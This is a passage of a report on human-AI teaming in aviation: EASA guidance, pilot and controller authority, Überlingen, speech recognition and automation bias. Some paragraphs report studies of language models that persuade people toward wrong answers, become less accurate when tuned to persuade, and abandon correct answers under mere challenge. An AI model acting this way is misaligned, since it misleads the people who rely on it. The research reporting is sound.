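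The crew won this argument by supplying a fact. If the captain had instead objected that cost mattered more than comfort, COMBI would only have had to recalculate, because the crew sets the priorities. Facts are harder to handle because the assistant needs a way to receive them and the crew can be wrong, perhaps because the delay was at another airport. COMBI should therefore show that Stuttgart dropped out because of a delay the crew reported, so that either pilot can correct the entry.

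Six airline pilots, averaging about 9,000 flying hours each, worked through diversions on the Marseille–Munich route using three versions of the assistant. The 1B version offered three routes that all served the pilot's top priority. The 2A version offered just one route for minor threats. The 2B version offered two compromises: one spread the losses evenly across the pilot's lower priorities, and the other weighed those losses against the gain on the top priority. The pilots rated 1B the most useful and 2A the least.

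The pilots decided fastest with 2A, which offered a single route. Hentati and colleagues suspect that some accepted it simply because it was there, even if it was not the best route for them. A study with six pilots and a mock-up can't establish that, but the possibility is a reason not to treat quick agreement as a sign of good teamwork.

### Proxima and decisions that cut across tasks

When EASA wrote the concept paper, it found no compelling example of a Level 2 system outside research, so a task force of its scientific committee invented Proxima, a virtual co-pilot for a large airliner with a single pilot. In EASA's scenario, the aircraft is descending towards Frankfurt when the autopilot fails, and the pilot has to fly by hand until landing. Meanwhile, Proxima can handle the navigation computer, the radio, the landing gear and the failure, and it monitors the pilot for overload or incapacitation.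 Air traffic controllers tell the pilot if they doubt that Proxima is working properly.

Prototypes have since flown, though in much simpler settings. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* describes how four test pilots flew a four-seat aircraft with an AI co-pilot through simulated emergencies in May 2025.

EASA's scenario describes what Proxima can do but not what happens when the pilot disagrees with it. Suppose that at 1,000 feet the aircraft is flying too fast to land under the airline's rules. The pilot intends to continue the approach, but Proxima calculates that a go-around is better. The pilot operates the flight controls, while Proxima operates the landing gear and the radio. If each acted independently, Proxima would raise the landing gear and tell the tower that the aircraft was going around while the pilot was landing it.

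EASA's principle that each task belongs to one party does not prevent disagreement over a decision that spans several tasks. A go-around, for example, involves thrust, pitch, flaps, gear and radio. An applicant would have to assign such decisions separately from the tasks they involve.

Airlines already have a good rule for this decision. Typically, either pilot may call for a go-around, and the pilot flying must comply. A junior first officer can therefore stop a bad landing without having to persuade the captain. The rule works because going around is nearly always the safer choice. Extending it to Proxima is attractive, but the system would have to be very unlikely to call for a go-around wrongly, because going around has its own risks, especially for one tired pilot without an autopilot.

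### Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided at night near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that detects nearby aircraft and, if one comes too close, issues a "resolution advisory" to climb or descend. The two units coordinate their advisories so that one crew is instructed to climb and the other to descend. Most of the clock times below come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigation bureau.

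| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

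One of the Tupolev pilots pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down, and they kept descending. The controller, who was working alone while a colleague rested, did not know that either crew had received a TCAS instruction.

Either plan would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it, but they followed different plans and descended into each other. The Tupolev crew could not have settled the matter by consulting the rules, which BFU found incomplete and partly contradictory. According to Albright (2012), in *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937*, American regulations clearly put TCAS first, while those of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) did not address the question.

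BFU concluded that the only acceptable procedure after an advisory is to comply at once and then tell the controller. Trying to clarify the situation first could use up the time needed to avoid the collision. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, ICAO gave resolution advisories precedence over controllers' instructions in November 2003. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, a European rule that Britain has kept, requires pilots to follow an advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict".

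TCAS takes priority over the controller partly because it has better information. FlightGlobal explains that the controller's radar updates more slowly and less accurately, particularly when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. Eurocontrol made an exception to this priority for fundamentals such as avoiding the ground, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

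Crews do not always follow a clear rule. In SKYbrary's *A319 / PRM1, en-route, near Fribourg Switzerland, 2011*, an experienced business-jet crew abandoned a TCAS climb because a controller told them to descend. Their jet and an Airbus passed 50 feet apart vertically and 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally. Investigators could not explain why the crew followed the controller instead of TCAS. EASA has also warned that crews may read some manuals as permission to ignore an advisory when they think they can see the other aircraft.

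### Can an AI recognise a poor decision?

TCAS has priority for a single hazard, with a few simple commands and a clear end. HF-07 requires much broader judgement. The system has to judge a pilot's decision against its own picture of the situation, which may be wrong when the pilot's is right.

In the earlier descent, the controller changed the runway to 27 Right by radio, but the assistant still had 27 Left. The pilot correctly turns towards 27 Right. An assistant that met HF-07 exactly as written would treat this as an approach to the wrong runway, with very little time left, and raise the alarm. A pilot who trusted the assistant would then line up with 27 Left, which is the wrong runway.

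False alarms could easily outnumber true ones even if the assistant were usually right. Suppose pilots make 1,000 decisions under time pressure and 20 are poor. An assistant that catches 90% of the poor decisions and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones will raise 18 true alarms and 49 false ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% still leaves about 10 false alarms.

EASA accepts in its guidance that a decision can be judged only by the information available to the person making it. But to apply that standard, the AI system would need to have the same information as the pilot, including what the pilot has just heard on the radio.

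A better idea, from Proxima's description, is for the system to identify any mismatch between its own information relevant to a decision and the information available to the pilot. An alert based on that mismatch would not need to judge the pilot. "Assigned runway: 27 Left in system" takes a second to read, and a pilot who heard the runway change knows immediately which runway is right. "Unsafe approach" would leave the pilot searching for the problem at low altitude.

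### Who gets the last word?

The main schemes for dividing authority differ in how they treat a user who doesn't respond.

| Scheme | If the user does nothing | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval, with a full veto | Nothing happens | Decisions with time to think, such as a diversion | A good proposal lapses when the user is busy |
| Time-limited veto | The system goes ahead | Frequent, reversible changes | Silence may mean that the user never saw the proposal |
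| Machine priority in a defined emergency | The machine's instruction stands, or the machine acts | A narrow hazard that leaves seconds to respond | A false detection can itself cause an accident |

Pham and colleagues favour human approval in air traffic control. The AI would explain its recommendation, and the controller would accept, reject or modify it. They also warn that a controller who comes to rely on the AI may stop paying attention, and would then still have a veto but not use it.

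The time-limited veto is the sixth of the psychologist Thomas Sheridan's ten levels of automation, which *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* reproduces. ISA and HAIKU's assistant for remote towers both work this way. Suppose a system makes 1,000 proposals, of which 950 are right, and the user is too busy to respond to one in five but judges the rest correctly. Requiring human approval would then cause 190 good proposals to lapse, while a time-limited veto would let 10 bad ones go ahead. The veto is therefore better only if a bad change does less than 19 times as much harm as missing a good one. That may be true of the order of strips on a controller's display, but probably not of a clearance to enter a runway.

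Some AI actions finish before a human can veto them. In an automatic taxiing system that EASA examined with Boeing, the pilots can override the system at any point except when it reads a clearance back to ground control. It sends this message without the pilots' approval, and nobody can take the message back once a controller has acted on it. EASA still placed the system at Level 2A because it matched that level in every other respect. An applicant should list such actions and decide whether each needs human approval beforehand.

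With TCAS, a machine has priority, but the pilots normally still fly the manoeuvre, whereas some other systems act by themselves. The US Air Force fitted F-16 fighters with software that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground, and credits it with saving more than ten pilots. The software acts only when almost any conscious pilot would have pulled up, so it rarely interferes with one who is in control, and the pilot can override it. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated a risk of stalling. The pilots tried to counteract it, but 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019.

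Letting the machine overrule the person is easiest to defend when the hazard is narrow, the machine has better information than the person, independent sensors agree, and everyone affected knows the rule in advance. Collision avoidance mostly meets these conditions, but a general power to correct poor decisions would not.

### Why people accept a machine's answer

Even when it is clear who has the final say, a veto protects against bad advice only if people use it for good reasons. Whether they accept the advice depends partly on whether the machine solves problems the way they do, which researchers call strategic conformance.

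Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst tested whether air traffic controllers are more likely to accept a machine's advice when it matches their own way of solving a problem, in *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?* (2014). They recorded how 16 experienced controllers resolved conflicts between aircraft. Later they showed the controllers disguised versions of the same conflicts, with solutions presented as a computer's. Some were the controller's own earlier solutions, and others came from a colleague who had solved the conflict differently. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often and more quickly. But they also rejected roughly a quarter of them, so some apparent distrust of machines is probably due to people's own inconsistency.

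The later MAHALO project trained a machine-learning system on controllers' solutions and found a less consistent benefit from matching their style. Matching may therefore help most when a system is new. It also makes the user and the system more likely to miss the same problem. A design could match the user's style when several solutions are equally safe, such as turning one aircraft left or the other right, and depart from it when some solutions are safer than others.

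Virtual co-pilots built on language models would raise a newer concern about persuasion. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had people answer quiz questions while either a paid human or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them. When the model argued for correct answers, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points compared with people who answered alone. When it argued for wrong answers, accuracy fell by about 15 points. The model was more persuasive than the humans in both cases.

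In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well AI models persuaded nearly 77,000 people on political issues. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate. This matters for HF-08 because a supplier that tuned its assistant to win pilots' agreement might unintentionally make it less truthful. Pilots know far more about flying than these participants knew about the topics they discussed, but nobody has yet shown how much that protects them, particularly when they are tired or short of time.

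A language model can also give in too easily. In *Are You Sure?* (2023), Philippe Laban and colleagues found that models changed their answers 46% of the time when a user merely questioned them, which lowered their accuracy. Those models are old, but the test is still a good one for HF-06. The list of airports should change when the COMBI crew reports a 25-minute delay, but not when a captain only asks "are you sure?"

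The same standard could apply to the assistant. It could give a proposal and its reason once, and repeat them only if the situation changes or the danger becomes more urgent. Applicants could test its arguments as they would its explanations, by measuring how often pilots change their minds when the assistant is right and when it is wrong.

### Legal exposure for following or refusing advice

Users also have to consider the consequences they may face after a disagreement. The rules on TCAS show that a regulator can decide who is responsible as well as who has authority. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller is no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by the manoeuvre. But under the UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General*, the captain remains responsible for taking whatever action will best avert a collision, including manoeuvres based on an advisory.

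No equivalent rule yet covers advice from a system like COMBI or Proxima. Passengers usually claim compensation from the airline, so the greater personal risks for a pilot or controller are prosecution and the loss of a licence or job. In 2001, a trainee controller in Japan confused two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend while its TCAS was commanding a climb. The 747 narrowly missed another airliner, and the evasive manoeuvre injured dozens of people. Japan's Supreme Court upheld the criminal convictions of the trainee and the supervisor in 2010. After Überlingen, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company. European law protects aviation staff who report honest mistakes, but it does not override national criminal law.

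The best evidence on how outsiders might judge someone who disagrees with an AI comes from medicine. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, about 73% when an AI had detected the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, and 50% when the AI had missed it too.

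Whether following an AI's advice is legally safer can depend on what it recommends. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia and colleagues found that mock jurors were more lenient towards doctors who accepted an AI's advice to give standard treatment than towards those who rejected it. But when the AI recommended an unusual treatment, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard treatment gained no similar protection.

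Professional judges may reason differently from mock jurors, but pilots and controllers can become cautious about rejecting AI advice without predicting a verdict. A log that marks each refusal as "AI advice rejected" gives them a reason to accept doubtful advice, which weakens the veto that the safety case depends on. A fairer record would also include what the user could see and hear, what data the system had, and how many seconds the user had to decide. If a crew rejected Stuttgart because they had heard about a delay on the radio, an investigator could judge the decision by what they knew at the time.

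## What new risks come with speech, gesture and adaptive interfaces?

The crew that told COMBI about the delay at Stuttgart might have typed it, said it in ordinary English, used a fixed phrase or touched the airport on a map. Sixteen objectives in EASA's 2024 concept paper, HF-10 to HF-25, deal with such choices, and ten of them concern speech.

### What each channel offers

| Channel | What the user gains | What it costs |
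|---|---|---|
| Natural spoken language | No commands to learn; either side can ask for clarification | Ambiguity, and errors that take time to repair |
| Fixed spoken phrases | Each value has its place, so a missing one stands out | The user must remember the vocabulary and word order |
| Gesture | Works silently while the radio is busy | Needs a free hand, and is easy to trigger by accident |
| Conventional displays and controls | Exact, and the information stays visible | Needs eyes and usually hands |

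The phrase "descend flight level one nine zero" names a parameter and then gives its value, 19,000 feet, in three digits. A listener who receives only two digits knows that one is missing. "Take us down a bit, maybe one ninety" is easier to say, but it could be an instruction or a suggestion. EASA expects fixed phrases to reduce errors but require more mental effort, so under HF-16 the syntax should be easy for users to learn and apply. Pilots and controllers already know radio phraseology, so it is an obvious starting point for a supplier.

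Gesture, which for EASA includes eye movements, only carries information from the user to the system, so the system has to respond by other means. Under HF-17, gestures should match their commands, such as a finger pointing up for a climb. Under HF-18, the system must ignore unintended gestures, including those people make while talking. Under HF-19 and HF-20, it should recognise what the user meant and acknowledge it, for example with a pulsing green light. Red is a poor choice because cockpit rules reserve it for warnings.

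Touch gestures have had mixed results in air traffic control. *Multimodal Human Machine Interaction Technologies at Controller Working Positions* (Ohneiser, 2026) describes early DLR designs in which the controller's hand could cover aircraft on the radar screen. In a later trial, about a dozen controllers corrected a speech recogniser's output with either a mouse or touch gestures. With touch, they rated their workload slightly higher, at 78.5 against 74.2, but finished a side task 15% faster. Both ratings were lower than the 87.0 for entering everything with a mouse.

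### Lost words and wrongly filled gaps

EASA distinguishes two ways a spoken exchange can fail. In a misunderstanding, the listener does not get all of the literal message, perhaps because the radio cut out. In a misinterpretation, the listener fills in what the speaker left unsaid with something the speaker did not intend. Misinterpretations can be harder to correct, because a listener who has already filled the gap has no reason to ask about it.

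Speech recognisers can produce words when nobody is speaking. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that OpenAI's widely used Whisper recogniser produced words for 61.9% of 42 recordings of an empty room. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four other recognisers produced text for 25% to 36% of files that contained only noise.

Retraining can reduce this to 2.4% on the empty-room recordings. But *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* reports that the version of Whisper that was best at ignoring non-speech also deleted 58% of repeated speech. That would be a serious fault in a cockpit, where pilots repeat themselves when nobody has heard them and a distress call starts with "mayday" spoken three times.

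In a hypothetical example, an aircraft is at 21,000 feet with other traffic below it at 18,000. The pilot tells a voice-controlled assistant to descend to 19,000 feet, and the aircraft descends at 1,500 feet a minute.

| Time | What happens | Altitude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The pilot says "descend flight level one nine zero"; noise covers the "nine" | 21,000 feet |
| 2 seconds | The assistant fills the gap with "five", the usual level on this route, and starts down | 21,000 feet |
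| 5 seconds | It reads back "descending flight level one five zero" and displays 150 | 20,925 feet |
| 8 seconds | The pilot answers "negative, flight level one nine zero" | 20,850 feet |
| 11 seconds | The assistant selects 190 and reads it back, stressing the "nine" | 20,775 feet |
| 14 seconds | The pilot confirms | 20,700 feet |

The lost digit was a misunderstanding, which became a misinterpretation when the assistant filled the gap with "five". If the assistant had left the gap open, it could have asked for the level again. If the pilot had missed the readback, the aircraft would have passed 19,000 feet after 82 seconds and started to lose its 1,000 feet of separation from the traffic.

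HF-10 requires the system to acknowledge the user's intention, and EASA adds that the user must easily be able to detect a wrong interpretation. A beep at five seconds would have confirmed only that the assistant had received something. The readback exposed the error because it contained the number, and the display gave the pilot a second chance to notice the error. EASA also suggests reading an input back before acting on it. That would have taken a few seconds here, which is a minor delay for a routine descent but could be too long for an urgent turn.

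Under HF-11 and HF-12, the system should detect from users' replies and actions that they may have misunderstood or misinterpreted it. EASA lists signs such as several similar requests in a short time or a correction soon after an action. But pilots also do these things when the system is wrong. At eight seconds in the example, an assistant that treated these signs as pilot error might repeat "one five zero" with more emphasis. HF-13 offers other repairs, including questions, added context and a different channel. When the pilot's words conflict with the system's record, a question is the safest repair because it leaves open who is wrong.

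### How accurately do machines recognise aviation speech?

Researchers usually report a word error rate, which is the number of words the recogniser replaced, dropped or added, divided by the number spoken. In the DLR studies, a command counts as correct only if every part of it is right, including the type of instruction, its value and any condition. The first four rows below come from Ohneiser and the last from *Synthetic Audio Generation Framework for Air Traffic Control Speech Recognition* (2026).

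| Speech | Word error rate | Call signs correct | Commands correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna approach, simulator | – | – | 92.5% |
| Frankfurt apron, simulator | 3.1% | 97.4% | 91.8% |
| Remote control of several towers, simulator | – | 94.2% | 82.9% |
| Iceland en-route, operations room, 2022 | 5% for controllers, 10% for pilots | – | – |
| Air traffic speech, small Whisper model trained on real recordings, 2026 | 22.7% | – | – |

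If word errors fell at random, a ten-word instruction would be transcribed correctly only 73% of the time at Frankfurt's error rate (0.969¹⁰). The system did better partly because some words don't matter and partly because it had a list of the aircraft present. If the recogniser produces "four five three romeo" but the only similar flight is Austrian 452R, the software can correct the digit. Adding data on aircraft movements at Frankfurt raised the share of correct commands by more than 15 percentage points. These corrections are still inferences, and they can be wrong if the real caller is missing from the list.

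Recognition errors in altitudes and headings are harder to correct because many values are plausible. DLR's *A mutual understanding* gives the example of "heading two six zero", which sends an aircraft west. If "two" were misrecognised as "three", the aircraft would fly north. A word error rate counts this the same as a missed "good morning". *AIRHILT* (2025) makes the related criticism that the rate measures transcription but not how errors affect pilots and controllers in critical events.

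Those effects can be positive even with an imperfect recogniser, because people also make typing mistakes. At Vienna, the recogniser got 2.4% of commands wrong. For most of the others it missed, it produced no output, so the controller had to enter them. Ohneiser reports that missing or incorrect entries on the radar display fell from 11% to 4% with speech support. The remote tower system was more permissive, accepting its output after ten seconds unless the controller corrected it, even though it was the least accurate of the three tested in simulators.

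Accents and noise explain some of the gap between simulators and real radio. In *Synthetic Audio Generation Framework for Air Traffic Control Speech Recognition*, training on real recordings cut the small Whisper model's word error rate from 63.3% to 22.7%. Adding artificial speech in a single "normalised" accent raised the rate to 25.9%, while converting native speakers' recordings into non-native accents helped. An applicant should therefore test with the range of accents it expects in service.

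The effect of stress is harder to assess. EASA warns that stress and workload can change a person's speech enough to degrade recognition, but it gives no figures, and the effect can't be measured from recordings of calm controllers in a simulator. Speech input is most attractive when a pilot's hands and eyes are busy, which is often when the pilot's voice changes.

Speech recognition can also check what people say to each other. Studies from the 1990s, which Ohneiser considers still representative, found errors in about 1 readback in 100. In the Icelandic trials, controllers staged such errors and the system detected 80% of them. At that rate, it would catch about 8 of the 10 errors expected in 1,000 ordinary readbacks. If it also misrecognised 2.4% of the controllers' instructions, as the system in Vienna did, it could raise about 24 false alarms. According to Ohneiser, the command error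 rate must be below 0.2% to keep false alarms acceptable.

### Language models as assistants

A speech interface can transcribe an instruction correctly and still misinterpret what it requires. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models on 1,000 accurate transcripts from ground control at Singapore's Changi airport. The best model, GPT-5.1, got the action and all its critical details right 42% of the time. The leading models were good at identifying call signs but less reliable on runways, gates and conditions such as where to stop.

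When Chang and colleagues gave a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, input from speech recognisers, its score fell from 16% to zero. The test was harsh because the recognisers had no training on air traffic speech, and the models received no examples and no list of nearby aircraft. Developers have also released much stronger models since. The result is weak evidence of what a specialised system could do, but it shows why an applicant should test the whole chain from microphone to action.

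Another approach is to give a language model a narrower task. *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with a small classifier to check readbacks. The system classified 91% of exchanges correctly, including some of an unfamiliar type, and supplied the right correction for 97% of faulty readbacks. The dialogues were partly artificial, so real radio exchanges would probably be harder.

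Trials with working pilots or controllers are still rare. The eight pilots who tried AdaptiveCoPilot used it for preflight procedures, when there is time to correct a wrong answer. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests language-model agents on emergencies, but in a simulated cockpit without a human crew. The agents skipped steps in some runs and sometimes followed general flying knowledge when the aircraft's manual required something else. A pilot would find the second error hard to catch by ear, because the advice would sound like good airmanship.

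EASA expects human-like conversation to make people too optimistic about what a system can do, so HF-15 requires a system that uses natural speech to inform users of its capabilities and limits. For example, an assistant may answer a question about Zurich's weather fluently without having access to the airport's runway closures. Telling users about that limit when they ask about Zurich would be more useful than giving them a general warning before the flight.

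### Taking turns and switching off speech

Under HF-14, the system's speech must not interfere with the user's other conversations or activities. The system must wait for pauses, recognise when a question is meant for someone else, and stay silent on request. EASA allows an urgent message to interrupt a less important discussion. A single pilot may have to choose between listening to the assistant and listening to the controller if the assistant has something urgent to report while the controller is giving an instruction. A supplier would have to rank the assistant's messages in advance and test them against live radio traffic.

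The risk also depends on how speech is routed. *AIRHILT* describes one arrangement in which the controller's voice goes through the assistant before anything reaches the pilot, and another in which the pilot hears the original while the assistant processes a copy. The second is safer if the assistant can invent or delete words, because the pilot can compare the assistant's output with the original.

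HF-21 requires that users can switch off natural speech and continue by other means. EASA doesn't accept a mute button alone, because muting an assistant also silences information the pilot still needs. The system must provide a display, keyboard or other alternative, confirm that the alternative works, and offer a way back to speech. It should also tell users before it suspends speech because its recognition has become too poor.

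To do so, it has to assess the dialogue in real time, as HF-22 requires. One simple measure is how often the user repeats a command. If a recogniser normally gets 92% of commands right the first time, two failures in a row should happen by chance only about once in 156 attempts (0.08 × 0.08). Two failures in a row are therefore a reasonable sign that noise, a fault or a change in the user's voice is affecting recognition, and a third attempt is likely to fail too.

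EASA's guidance is inconsistent about when a system should switch to fixed phrases. Under HF-21, they are not an alternative when noise or a strained voice has degraded natural speech, but under HF-23, the system should switch to them when performance degrades. Both provisions can make sense if the response depends on the cause of the problem. Fixed phrases help when the system receives the words but can't settle their meaning, while a display is better when it can't make out the words.

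Trials of voice interfaces should include failed commands. In *CR comments to NHTSA on proposed information collection*, Consumer Reports reminds the US road safety regulator that its own earlier research found frequent errors when drivers used voice controls. The group argues that error-free trials would miss the distraction of repeating, correcting or abandoning a command. A cockpit trial that discarded failed commands would miss it too.

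### Channels that change by themselves

Under HF-24, a system should combine or change channels to suit the task. It might speak while the pilot's hands are on the controls, and use a display or vibration while the pilot is listening to the radio. Vibration has some support from a simulator study that Ohneiser helped with, in which 70 American private and other general aviation pilots flew near bad weather. Pilots whose bracelets vibrated when the weather display changed were more aware of the weather and had a lower workload than those with only the display, although both groups kept a similar distance from the storms. The FOCUS wristband, which nobody noticed, vibrated continuously, so its vibration never signalled an event.

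Under HF-25, the system should also adapt automatically to the user's state and apparent preferences. This could create a new form of the mode confusion that caused trouble in glass cockpits. Suppose an assistant normally announces runway changes aloud. During a busy descent, it estimates that the pilot is overloaded and shows the next change only on a screen. The pilot has learned that silence means no change, and so continues towards the old runway.

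Some triggers are easier to predict than others. A pilot can hear that the radio is busy and learn that messages then appear on the display, but cannot perceive when a computer's workload estimate crosses a threshold. EASA wants the system to propose a change of channel at first and let the user override it, which reduces surprise but gives an overloaded pilot another question to answer. For important messages, it is better to always keep a copy in one fixed place on the display and let the system adapt only by adding other channels.

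The estimate may also be wrong. A startle detector that raised more than 130 false alarms an hour would repeatedly switch channels while the pilot was calm. EASA suggests detecting stress from the voice, but a cold can also change the voice, and a system tuned to an average speaker may misjudge someone who always talks fast. Testing would have to show how often the interface changes when it shouldn't, and whether users notice each time.

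### Privacy and the pilot's licence

Sensors that measure heart rate, gaze or stress also collect information that an employer or licensing authority might want. European data protection law gives health data special protection. The EU AI Act bans systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and its recitals treat detecting pilot fatigue separately. A cockpit workload monitor therefore has a plausible legal basis, but an airline that reused its data to judge which captains stay calm under pressure would have a much weaker one.

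Pilots have a more immediate reason for concern, because sensor data could put their medical certificates at risk. They must hold a certificate to fly, and European rules forbid them to fly if they know of a decline in fitness that might make them unsafe. A wristband meant to measure workload might also detect an irregular heartbeat. In *Healthcare Avoidance in Aircraft Pilots Due to Concern for Aeromedical Certificate Loss* (2022), William Hoffman and colleagues surveyed 3,765 pilots, and 56% reported having avoided health care in some way because they feared losing their certificate. For the same reason, some pilots would probably wear a sensor loosely or leave it off, and the interface would then adapt to bad or missing data.

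Processing the signals on board and deleting them at once would ease these fears. But EXP-09 requires the system's inputs to be recorded for investigators, including a heart-rate reading that moved a warning from the loudspeaker to the screen. A compromise would be to store only the system's conclusion, such as "workload high", and the time it changed the channel. Investigators would then know why the warning had moved, but they couldn't check whether the pilot had been overloaded.

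## What errors do people make when they work with AI?

AI assistants have almost no service record in cockpits and control towers, so designers have to predict users' errors mostly from experiments and from medicine, where AI is already in routine use. The evidence shows that people sometimes accept wrong advice, miss problems the AI has not flagged, and reject correct advice. They may also lose skill at tasks the AI has taken over.

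### The first automation-bias experiments

The classic experiments date from the 1990s. In one, described in Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. For half of the students, a computer aid announced these events and told them what to do.

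The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. Six times it announced nothing, and six times it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments were always right.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions. Researchers call missing an unannounced event an omission error and following a wrong instruction a commission error.

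Even so, students with the aid handled more events correctly overall, 88.7 out of 100 compared with 83.7 for those without it, because it helped them with the 88 events where it worked. If they had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, this overall benefit would have disappeared once the aid failed on about 20 events in 100.

Doubting the aid did little to protect the students from its errors. On average, they thought about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task tended to follow more wrong instructions.

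### Crews, training and accountability

Aviation's usual safeguard is a second person, but Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students working in pairs made as many errors of both kinds as students working alone. The second student in each pair also had to solve multiplication problems, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties, so the pairs had no full-time monitor.

Skitka also reported on two simpler remedies. Displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction had no effect. Training that explained automation bias cut the average number of wrong instructions users followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six. It did not reduce missed events, probably because users can check an instruction they receive, but nothing prompts them to check when an alert is missing.

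Professional pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had glass-cockpit pilots fly scenarios in which the automation failed. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Pilots were also likely to "remember" confirming evidence that had not been there. An investigator who relied on interviews could therefore wrongly conclude that a crew had checked the automation.

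In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed two decades of such research and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. They seem right that these measures cannot eliminate the bias, but getting people to follow a third fewer wrong instructions is still worthwhile.

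### Wrong advice and missing alerts in medicine

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead doctors too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These results don't predict how often doctors are misled in hospitals, where AI products are wrong much less often and ratings affect patients.

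AI errors can still mislead doctors who have been trained to use AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, which Sánchez also reviews. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in using AI. One group could consult a language model with deliberate errors in three of six cases. They reasoned less accurately than the group whose model had no deliberate errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

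Inexperienced users may have the most to gain and the most to lose from AI. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

Some of this deference is to advice in general rather than to AI in particular. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. A fair trial of a virtual co-pilot might therefore also measure how often pilots follow wrong advice from a human colleague.

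A missing alert can do as much harm as a wrong one. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found a similar effect but also a benefit. Their radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, and read them again with AI six weeks later. With AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found before and found 16 they had missed. But they recalled only 53 of the 379 healthy women for further tests, down from 124, and took 13 seconds to read each examination instead of 21. When the AI flagged nothing, the readers often dropped a suspicion, and about two-thirds of these suspicions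 were false.

### Rejecting correct advice

People also fail to benefit from correct advice. In the dermatology task, participants whose first answer was wrong adopted the AI's correct answer only about 10% of the time.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions, or they may have asked poor questions and never received them. The trial did not measure which, so it is better evidence that physicians left available help unused than that they rejected good advice. Models have improved greatly since, but doctors benefit from a better model only if they use the help it can provide.

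Ignoring a system's alerts can be reasonable if most of them are false. Sánchez describes how hundreds of American hospitals installed a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers later found that about 88% of its alerts were false and that it missed two-thirds of cases. A nurse who dismissed every alert would usually have been right, but would also have dismissed the roughly 12% that were real. Pilots could likewise start ignoring a cockpit assistant that warns of poor decisions.

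### The Swedish mammography trial

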